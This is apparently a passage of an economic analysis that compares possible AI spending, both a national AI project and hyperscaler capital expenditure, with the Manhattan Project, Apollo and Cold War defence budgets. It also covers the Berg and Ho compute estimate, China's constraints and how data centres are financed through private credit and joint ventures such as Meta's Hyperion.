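The data centres and chips used for AI are the closest counterparts to those plants today. The plants could go on making material for more bombs, just as developers can train one model after another in the same data centre. A single training run is more like producing the material for one bomb. Brookings divides the project's cost by the four bombs and test devices it had produced and gets $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars. This average assigns the full cost of the plants to their first few months of output, much like assigning a data centre's full purchase price to the first model trained there.

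Whether AI spending has already passed the Manhattan Project's as a share of GDP depends on which AI spending is counted. Grok 4's training run cost 0.0015 per cent of American GDP, so the cost of a run could grow 260-fold before it matched the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. But the whole industry's yearly capital expenditure on AI is already nearly eight times that share. OpenAI's planned total spending on compute for 2026 falls between the two, at 0.16 per cent of GDP, less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share.

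The data-centre build-out is the better physical counterpart to the Manhattan Project, because most of the project's money also went into production capacity. But it is a poor measure of what a government would pay, because many competing companies own the data centres and customers pay for part of their use, whereas the bomb had one buyer and earned no revenue.

Carey applied the precedent to the cost of one experiment, but a government would first have to buy or rent the hardware. If it spent $128 billion on a cluster, kept the chips for four years and trained a model on them for four months, the run's amortised cost would be about $11 billion. At the current growth rate, run costs would reach $11 billion about two years before they reached $128 billion. A government could get a larger run from the same budget by renting existing capacity from companies, if they had enough to spare.

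Cold War nuclear spending also went more to deploying weapons than to building warheads. Designing and building the warheads accounted for only 7 per cent of the $5.8 trillion that the AIP article gives as the full cost of the arsenal, including future clean-up. Bombers, missiles, submarines and other means of deploying them accounted for 56 per cent. In AI, the equivalent of these delivery systems is the computing capacity that serves finished models to users. A spending ceiling for AI as a whole has to cover that capacity too, so only part of the total would be available for training.

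### What governments chose and what they could have paid

The bomb's share of GDP reflects what the government spent on it, which was almost certainly less than it could have spent. When the project took 1 per cent of federal outlays, defence as a whole took 87 per cent. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the bomb at $20 billion by August 1945, American tanks at $64 billion and the entire war at about $3.3 trillion. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the programme for the B-29 bomber, the type of aircraft that dropped the atomic bombs, cost about $3 billion in the money of the time, more than the atomic project itself.

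The government also kept paying for the Manhattan Project as its cost rose. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, but the project eventually cost $2.2 billion. This fifteenfold difference slightly exaggerates the overrun, because the final figure covers two more years. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that in December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for President Roosevelt, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", without knowing what the project was for.

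The Manhattan Project's managers spent heavily to save time. They designed production plants around three unproven processes at once and skipped the usual pilot stage, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. There is little reason to think the government would have given up if one of the processes had cost twice as much, since even doubling the cost of the whole project would have raised its share of government outlays in the peak year only from 1 to 2 per cent.

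For the Manhattan Project, materials and labour were much scarcer than money. Veterans Breakfast Club reports an estimate that the project was using over half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943. It used a much smaller share of the country's electricity, about 0.9 per cent by a count that Wellerstein cites. A programme can therefore cost a small share of GDP and still use much of the supply of a particular input. AI's scarce inputs today include high-bandwidth memory and electrical power, so a budget set as a share of GDP may be impossible to spend at current prices.

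British scientists made important theoretical advances early in the war, but Britain lacked the resources for a full bomb programme while it was fighting for survival, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). It reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to the project's sites instead. The same $2 billion would have been a much larger share of Britain's smaller economy, so American peak-year shares are an unreliable guide to what smaller countries could spend.

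### Why the money was available

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. Both programmes responded to a threat from a foreign rival. Each had a single goal, and anyone could tell when it was met. The government was the only customer, so neither programme had to make a profit. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to succeed in the market.

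President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war" in 1977, but spending on energy research peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP in 1980. The research still cost more in total than Apollo ($118 billion against $98 billion in 2008 dollars) because it went on for 35 years. In 2009 a member of Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" with seven technical goals, but the House of Representatives rejected it by 256 votes to 172. Official talk of an "AI Manhattan Project" is therefore weak evidence that a government would spend 0.4 per cent of GDP on one.

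AI has some features of both. The fear of falling behind a rival resembles the threat that drove the bomb and Apollo, but AI companies sell mainly to private customers, and building more capable models has no agreed end point. A vague goal does not necessarily keep spending low. Schwartz notes that nuclear deterrence never had a fixed target either. In 1957 the chief of naval operations, Arleigh Burke, thought 720 warheads on submarines safe from attack would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, when the United States already had almost six times as many deployed. Energy research also lacked a clear end point, yet the arsenal's average share of GDP was roughly 20 times the energy programme's peak share. The perceived threat explains this difference better than the clarity of the goal does.

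Secrecy made the bomb easier to pay for. Roosevelt used discretionary funds for the early work, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked where the money was going. They could do this partly because $0.9 billion was easy to hide in a wartime budget of $91 billion. The same share of GDP today would be $128 billion, about a seventh of the defence budget, and chip purchases on that scale would show up in suppliers' accounts. During the Cold War the government obscured much larger sums by spreading them over many budgets, so that neither Congress nor the public saw a total.

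Rearmament also began with workers and factories idled by the Depression, so war production could grow without taking all its inputs from civilian use. AI chip factories have no comparable spare capacity. A government that suddenly bought $128 billion of AI chips would compete with companies already trying to buy them, and part of its spending would raise prices or displace private orders. Buying or renting existing data centres would avoid some of this but add less to the country's total computing capacity.

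### How high a ceiling the precedents support

A ceiling well below 1 per cent of GDP fits what the government has done outside a major war. Apollo had broad political support and a rival to beat, but took only 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year. That peak was short, and federal spending on space, general science and technology fell by a quarter between fiscal 1966 and 1969, the year of the first Moon landing. The fall does not prove that taxpayers had reached their limit, because NASA needed less money once it had built most of the rockets and facilities. But Apollo does not show that a country can sustain spending of even 0.4 per cent of GDP on one civilian project for long, let alone increase it several-fold each year.

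The same share of GDP would also be a larger share of the defence budget today than in 1944 or 1966. The Manhattan Project cost about 1 per cent of defence spending in 1944, and Apollo cost the equivalent of 5 per cent in 1966. An AI project costing 0.4 per cent of GDP would equal 14 per cent of defence spending in 2026. A project on the scale of Carey's 1 per cent would equal 36 per cent, and one costing 4.5 per cent of GDP would exceed the whole defence budget by more than half. The government could raise new money instead of taking it from the armed forces, but it already borrows heavily. Federal debt held by the public was 44 per cent of GDP in 1940, before the US entered the war, and about 100 per cent in 2026.

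Supporters of a high ceiling can point to how quickly budgets have grown when the government felt threatened. Defence spending rose from 5.0 per cent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 14.2 per cent in 1953. The same increase today would be about $2.9 trillion a year, nine times Carey's ceiling. Even Reagan's peacetime build-up raised defence spending by 1.3 per cent of GDP between 1980 and 1986, or more than $400 billion a year now. Nuclear weapons cost an average of about 2 per cent of GDP for over half a century. Paul Warnke, who directed arms control under President Carter, thought that public debate would have made little difference, because Americans saw the arsenal as insurance and did not mind paying for it.

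The weakness in this argument is that defence budgets cover many things, including soldiers, fuel and maintenance, and no single weapon has taken 14 per cent of American GDP. The nuclear arsenal is a closer precedent for a long AI race than the whole defence budget, because it was a single family of technologies that needed factories, research and constant replacement. It supports a ceiling of around 2 per cent of GDP for a rivalry that lasts decades. For one government project without a war, the evidence better supports 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, and Carey's 1 per cent is slightly high. None of these figures is an absolute limit, since a government that believed its survival was at stake could spend far more.

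The Second World War is the closest historical match for the growth in training costs. American defence spending rose from $1.7 billion in fiscal 1940 to $66.7 billion in 1943, or about 3.4-fold a year, almost exactly as fast as the cost of the largest training runs has grown since 2020. To pay for the war, the government tripled its receipts as a share of GDP between 1940 and 1944 and let its debt grow to more than annual GDP. Defence spending reached 37 per cent of GDP by 1943. Growth in spending then slowed to 19 per cent in 1944 and 5 per cent in 1945.

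## What a government could spend in an AI race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The proposal was the commission's top recommendation but did not include a budget. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme for using AI in science, which he also compared to the Manhattan Project. He launched it by executive order, which cannot appropriate money.

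In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a US national AI project could complete. They assumed that the government would lead the project, pool private companies' chips and invest as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA took at its peak, or between $122 billion and $244 billion a year. They concluded that the project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4.

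### Two ways to reach the estimate

Berg and Ho first calculated how much compute the money would buy. An H100 provided about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, which implies a price of about $45,000 per chip. They set aside a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware and assumed that price-performance would improve by 30 per cent a year. Three years of spending at the higher budget would then buy

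0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second,

the speed of about 17 million H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, with 8-bit numbers to double the speed, these chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The lower budget would pay for half as much. If price-performance instead improved by 49 per cent a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, the same money would buy 18 per cent more.

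In their second calculation, Berg and Ho counted the chips that American companies would own anyway. AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and if Nvidia's sales followed their trend, buyers would add an average of about $230 billion a year. Together this came to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they estimated could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That estimate looks too high. With the utilisation and number format of the first calculation, 27 million H100s would perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in that time, close to the headline figure.

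Berg and Ho estimated that these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first. The generating capacity might cost $8 billion, far less than the chips.

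The power requirement is probably higher. Berg and Ho lowered their estimate of the chips' power draw in proportion to the 40 per cent utilisation, but a chip that is waiting for data still uses much of its rated power. If every chip drew full power throughout, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas capacity. Splitting the run between several sites would make the power easier to obtain, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data.

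### New money and pooled chips

The two calculations give similar results because the government's budget of $244 billion a year was about the same as the $230 billion that companies were expected to spend. If the government bought the chips that companies would otherwise have bought, it would control more of the country's compute without increasing the total.

Pooling would still allow a larger run, because rival companies each own a fraction of the country's chips. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, enough to bring scaling forward by about a year. They expected the whole project to gain two years. If compute grows fourfold a year, two years of growth is a factor of 16, so the remaining factor of three or four would have to come from extra chips or from using more of the pooled chips for one run. Using more of the pooled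 chips would be disruptive. OpenAI, for example, could not keep its products running if the government took all of its chips for 100 days.

American policy has not moved towards forced pooling. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

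Berg and Ho gave several reasons why a national project might achieve less than they calculated, and they neither predicted nor recommended one. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, might persuade the government to start one but would also cut the supply of chips. Developers also have to test their methods on smaller models before a very large run, and more money does little to speed this up. GPT-4.5 took more time and staff effort to train than OpenAI had expected. The estimate also leaves out how much such large purchases would raise chip prices.

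Private spending has since exceeded the imagined government budget of $244 billion. Large American cloud companies invested more than $300 billion in 2025 (Bego, 2026, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*), and by May 2026 the industry's capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. A government that added $244 billion to that would increase purchases by about a quarter, equivalent to less than two months of growth if compute normally grows fivefold a year. In 2025 the same sum would have roughly doubled American purchases, equivalent to about five months of growth.

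The first calculation assumed three years of funding, so the deadline has also become much harder to meet. At Berg and Ho's prices, a single payment of $244 billion in 2027 would buy enough hardware for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is only twice the compute the largest run would use at the end of 2027 if training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4. For a much larger run by then, a government would have to rely mainly on chips that companies already own.

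### How a rival changes the calculation

A state may spend more on AI because a rival is doing so. The economist Gordon Tullock described a simple model of such contests in 1980. Two states compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. If the rival spends y, a state gets the best expected return by spending

x = √(V × y) − y

Suppose winning the race is worth $800 billion to each side. If the rival spends $50 billion, a government's best reply is to spend $150 billion. If the rival spends $200 billion, the best reply is also $200 billion, and neither side can then gain by changing its budget. Each has an even chance of winning, just as it would if both had spent $1 billion. If the rival spends more than $200 billion, the best reply falls because catching up becomes too expensive. It is back to $150 billion when the rival spends $450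 billion. A government that raises its budget can therefore lead its rival to spend more, but raising it beyond $200 billion can lead the rival to spend less.

Budgets rise further when a small lead in spending is likely to decide the contest. If each side's chance of winning depends on the square of its spending, both spend half the prize's value and, on average, gain nothing. Many people in Washington saw AI as this kind of contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, saying that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins".

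The model leaves out responses other than spending. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, partly because China might sabotage it. Sabotage could cost far less than a matching programme. Nobody can measure the value of the prize, so the model explains why budgets rise together but cannot predict their size.

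Federal receipts are roughly 17 per cent of American GDP, so raising $244 billion a year through taxes would mean increasing receipts by about 4.5 per cent. If the government borrowed the money at 4 per cent interest instead, each year of the project would add about $10 billion to annual interest costs. A larger defence budget would have some precedent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its recommended budget at 3.22 per cent of GDP. Returning to the 50-year average of 4.1 per cent would provide an extra $280 billion or so a year, enough for the larger of Berg and Ho's budgets.

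Other military needs can quickly absorb money meant for AI. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that the war with Iran drained the operations accounts that pay for most military AI software, and that the navy cut training exercises and flight hours. One estimate put the war's extra cost at $34 billion to $42 billion, about a sixth of the larger project budget. The White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, none of it dedicated to the AI software that its own directives required. Lackey works for a company that sells such software, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the shortage.

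Even a government with enough money may not be able to buy all the AI hardware it wants. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) lists chip factories, advanced lithography machines, electricity, engineers and electricians among the physical limits on the AI race. If the supply of AI hardware were fixed for a year and private buyers still spent $1 trillion, a government that spent another $244 billion would raise prices by about 24 per cent and get a fifth of the hardware.

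### The Soviet defence burden

The Soviet Union kept up a military competition with a richer country for decades, but the share of output it spent is disputed. Its published defence budget was 17 to 20 billion roubles a year in the 1980s, a little over 2 per cent of output. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion roubles, or about 9 per cent. The CIA raised its estimate from 6 to 8 per cent to 11 to 13 per cent in 1976, and to 15 to 17 per cent by the mid-1980s. Some outside critics, including the economists Henry Rowen and Charles Wolf, thought the true share was 20 to 25 per cent or more.

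The CIA made its 1976 revision because analysts had learned that Soviet factories spent far more roubles making weapons than previously estimated, not because they had found many more weapons. A high defence burden can therefore reflect inefficient production as well as determination.

Part of the remaining disagreement was about the size of the Soviet economy. If it was half as large as the American economy, 15 per cent of Soviet output equalled 7.5 per cent of American GDP. If it was only 30 per cent as large, the same amount was 25 per cent of Soviet output. Either way, the Soviet Union spent somewhat more than the 6.2 per cent of American GDP that the United States spent on defence in 1986.

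A state with half its rival's output can therefore match its rival's spending, if it is willing to spend more than twice the share of its output and can make its citizens live with fewer consumer goods. Economists disagree about how much defence spending contributed to the Soviet Union's collapse, so the Soviet case does not establish the largest share a state can bear. Any total for defence spending, including the Soviet one, also overstates what a state might spend on AI alone.

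The Soviet Union spent heavily on computing and could direct scientists and factories to work on it, but its machines remained years behind the West's. In the late 1960s its planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and Western export controls restricted what they could import.

### Public money in 2025 and 2026

The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, contains the largest recent American request for public AI funding. The department asked for $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", $2.4 billion for classified AI capabilities and $0.5 billion for AI projects meant to speed up adoption. The total of $48.9 billion is about 0.15 per cent of GDP, less than half of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

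Only part of the $46 billion would pay for training models. It also covers regional data centres near military commands and small computing units that troops can move in containers. MeriTalk describes it as funding for a multi-year effort, so the yearly cost could be much lower. DefenseScoop reports a request of close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the facilities to run them. Some or all of that money may be part of the same $46 billion.

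Congress may not provide the money. The department sought mandatory funds, which are separate from the regular yearly defence budget, for AI and other priorities (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The administration expected $350 billion of these funds to come from a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. By July 2026 leading Republican appropriators had cast doubt on that bill, according to Lackey. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the request into regular funding. Most of that appears to be for munitions, missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones, which would leave little for the $46 billion AI programme.

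The $500 billion Stargate programme is much larger but mostly private. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025 without any federal funding. MGX is backed by the Abu Dhabi state, so some of the money comes from a foreign government.

In China the state pays for a larger share of AI investment. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital expenditure on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, and that the government would provide up to 400 billion yuan of it, or about $56 billion. That would be close to 0.3 per cent of China's GDP, twice the share of GDP that the Department of War requested. The estimate is uncertain because state-owned banks and telecom companies also invest, and it is unclear how much of their spending counts as public. In March 2025 China also announced a fund to attract 1 trillion yuan for AI and other technologies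 over 20 years, which is only about $7 billion a year.

The European Union announced a €200 billion AI investment programme, InvestAI, in February 2025. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the European Commission planned to add €50 billion. Spread over five years, the public part would be €10 billion a year, or about 0.06 per cent of the EU's GDP. The programme includes a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, about half as many as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025.

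A share of GDP is a poor guide to what the Gulf states can spend, because they can draw on savings from decades of oil and gas sales. The United Arab Emirates has a GDP of a little over $500 billion, 0.4 per cent of which is about $2 billion, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds own well over $1 trillion in assets. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would cost about $160 billion, or roughly 30 per cent of the country's GDP, at the same cost per gigawatt as the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana. Foreign partners will pay for part of it, and the state can spread its own share over many years. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns an AI company, Humain, which it launched in 2025 to build data centres and develop models.

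### What China could afford

China's GDP is about $20 trillion at market exchange rates. If China spent the same share of GDP on AI as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year, it would spend about $80 billion a year. At 2 per cent of GDP, about the share the United States spent on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, it would spend $400 billion. China's official defence budget for 2025 was about $250 billion, or roughly 1.3 per cent of GDP. Outside estimates are higher, but still far below the share the Soviet Union spent on defence. China therefore has room to spend much more on AI if its leaders choose to.

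China's economy is smaller than that of the United States, so the cost of the largest training run would reach any given share of its GDP sooner. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, the gap would be only about four and a half months. If export controls also doubled what China paid for each operation, the gap would widen to eleven months.

The supply of chips is a much tighter limit. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even at $45,000 each, these would have cost only $9 billion, so China could not have spent $80 billion on them. Huawei can increase its output, but China would also have to develop replacements for foreign chipmaking equipment, which takes years.

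China can get some chips in other ways, such as smuggling them or renting data centres abroad. American policy has also changed repeatedly. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed the decision that summer and said in December that it would allow sales of the faster H200. Such a decision can affect how much compute China can buy more than a large increase in its AI budget would.

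### Arms race or competition in adoption

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast because they are competing. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 to 25 per cent. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that AI research received $5 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, in fiscal 2020.

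He repeated the argument in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, using a Bloomberg figure of about 1 per cent from a couple of years earlier. He said this was too small for AI to count even as a priority, and that the Pentagon's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter. He described the rivalry as a competition to adopt AI. If American companies lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, but the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier in using AI, the companies' lead makes little difference to military strength.

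The fiscal 2027 request weakens Scharre's budget argument. It would give AI 3.4 per cent of the $1.45 trillion total. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure is more than three times the $14 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee set aside for buying and developing the Joint Strike Fighter. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also includes $74 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. Counting that money raises AI's share to about 8.5 per cent, although many of these systems use little AI. If Congress rejects the mandatory funds, AI's share could fall back towards Scharre's 1 per cent.

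The same request would increase the total American defence budget by about 42 per cent in a year, far above Wallace's threshold. But China's official defence budget grew by only 7.2 per cent in 2025, and the American increase would also pay for shipbuilding, missile defence and barracks repairs. A one-year request from one side does not meet Wallace's definition.

Ferguson takes the opposite view. He describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and argues that only finance and physical supply limit them. He compares the rivalry to the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for arms control. His account fits the speed of private investment better than Scharre's does, but most of that investment is not military. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies are driven by profit and are not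 building weapons. They are still seeking more defence contracts, according to Bego, so the line between commercial and military AI is blurring.

Scharre's argument is strongest for the AI that armed forces use today. If the US military is years behind in adoption, it would gain more from training staff and changing how units work than from a larger training run. The argument is weaker against people who want a national project because they expect the first AGI to be decisive. In their view, a six-month lead could matter a great deal, and the low military budget only means that private companies are paying for the race.

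Governments could also end up paying without starting a national project. Bego argues that if investors lost confidence in AI, security concerns could pressure governments to prop up the market. The public cost would then depend on how much companies had already borrowed and built.

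## How companies pay for AI infrastructure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the AI build-out. These five American companies are known as hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres. Until recently they could cover the cost with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 their capital expenditure is outgrowing that cash, so how long that spending can keep rising depends increasingly on lenders and outside investors.

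### Capital expenditure since 2022

The five companies' combined capital expenditure was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 per cent in 2024 and 69 per cent in 2025, according to figures Wachter and Wachter compiled from company accounts and forecasts.

| $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
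| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The 2027 figures are less reliable than the rest, because no company had published a forecast for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated each one from signed contracts, planned leases and expected revenue. For example, they based Amazon's partly on its commitments to supply 2 gigawatts of computing capacity to OpenAI and 5 gigawatts to Anthropic.

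By the third quarter of 2026, spending was running slightly ahead of these forecasts. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest spenders, which exclude Oracle, invested more than $210 billion in the quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. These four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, compared with $690 billion in the table. Adding Oracle's $65 billion gives about $795 billion, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect a large increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion that year.

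The market research firm TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that all nine companies would spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The American companies accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the total in TrendForce's August forecast, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). If that share holds, the American companies would spend about $1.4 trillion in 2027, a quarter more than Wachter and Wachter estimated.

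Some of the extra money would pay for higher prices instead of more computing. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to equipment costs. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory chips would take 47 per cent of cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while the total grew by half. Those figures imply that spending on memory would more than double while all other spending fell by about 9 per cent. The 2027 share looks too high, because Alphabet spent only about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure budget on all servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and the rest on data centres. But even a smaller rise in memory's share would make computing capacity grow more slowly than budgets.

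From 2024 to 2026 the five companies' capital expenditure grew about 1.8-fold a year, roughly half as fast as the cost of the largest training runs. Even that rate could not last long, because another three years of it would raise their spending to about 13 per cent of American GDP in 2029, close to the defence budget's share during the Korean War.

### What the share of GDP leaves out

The GDP shares in the table are the companies' worldwide spending divided by US GDP, although some of their data centres are abroad. Many of the chips and servers they buy are also imported, and imports are not part of US GDP. A figure of 2.4 per cent therefore does not mean that AI investment makes up 2.4 per cent of the American economy.

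The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, used American construction and investment statistics instead. Its paper *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) put spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other electronics at about 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025. Data centres alone came to 0.5 per cent, less than half of Wachter and Wachter's figure for that year.

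Only part of the companies' spending is on AI. Amazon, for example, also buys warehouses, robots and satellites. Its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter of 2026. Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion spent in 2022 as the level before the boom. If the companies still spent that much on other things in 2026, about $600 billion would be left for AI, or 1.9 per cent of GDP.

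Other omissions make the total too low. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller data-centre companies (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) invested another $38 billion in 2025. Oracle's figure leaves out chips that customers supply for its data centres. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figure excludes the second half of that year and makes the rise in 2026 look steeper than it was. The largest omission is probably leased data centres, many of which are counted in another company's accounts or in no company's capital expenditure until the lease begins.

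### Why research budgets were a poor guide

Carey based the $20 billion ceiling for a technology company on research budgets. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's capital expenditure reached that amount every 23 days. One reason for the gap is that companies can finance data centres more easily than research. Most research spending reduces profit in the year it happens and leaves little that a lender could seize and sell. A data centre can earn rent for years, so a company can borrow against it. Accounting rules also spread its cost over its useful life, which Alphabet puts at six years for most servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centres. If a company buys $60 billion of servers and spreads the cost evenly over six years, its yearly profit falls by only $10 billion. The company pays the cash much sooner, so it can report large profits while running short of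 money to invest.

### From cash flow to borrowed money

Operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs, is the simplest source of investment money because the company needs no lender's approval and owes no interest. The five hyperscalers relied on it for years. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings paper (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), reports that their capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It projects more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

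Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders had $62 billion in free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the previous 12 months. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion for the quarter was partly due to its data centres, but it also paid a European fine and bought parts for chip systems that it plans to sell.

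A company that needs more than its cash flow can issue bonds in its own name, which give lenders a claim on the whole company. The hyperscalers entered the boom with much less debt than other American companies, so most had ample room to borrow. At the end of 2025, Meta's debt ratio, measured at the market value of its shares, was only 4 per cent, well below the 10 to 50 per cent that Cotra thought a large technology firm could borrow. Oracle, the smallest of the five spenders, announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for the following year's construction. Companies could also sell new shares, but Aldasoro and colleagues point out that this dilutes existing shareholders and depends on volatile share prices.

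Leasing lets a company use a data centre that someone else has paid to build, but it commits the company to years of payments, much as a loan would. According to figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's in Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, the hyperscalers had about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026.

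Alternatively, a company can share ownership with an investor in a joint venture, which usually borrows most of the money it needs. Some of these loans come from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses instead of buying bonds on a public market. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, broadly defined to include cloud and data businesses, up from almost nothing in the early 2010s. They projected $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley expected a much faster rise. It estimated that the hyperscalers' extra computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that private credit would supply about $800 billion of that.

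Many of these deals use a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own one project and borrow for it. Its lenders rely on the project's assets and contracts, and normally cannot claim the other assets of the companies behind it. This structure lets a hyperscaler or AI developer get more capacity without reporting all the debt as its own.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Hyperion, a data centre under construction in Louisiana, shows how such a deal divides ownership, debt and risk. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft puts its planned capacity at 2 gigawatts and its cost at about $30 billion. At the paper's average prices, the buildings and power connections for 2 gigawatts would cost $26 billion and the computing equipment another $56 billion, so the $30 billion probably excludes most of the chips.

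Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm that specialises in private credit, for about $2.5 billion and kept the other 20 per cent. Their new joint venture, Beignet, owns the data centre. In October 2025 Beignet borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the project's value, through bonds that it must repay by 2049.

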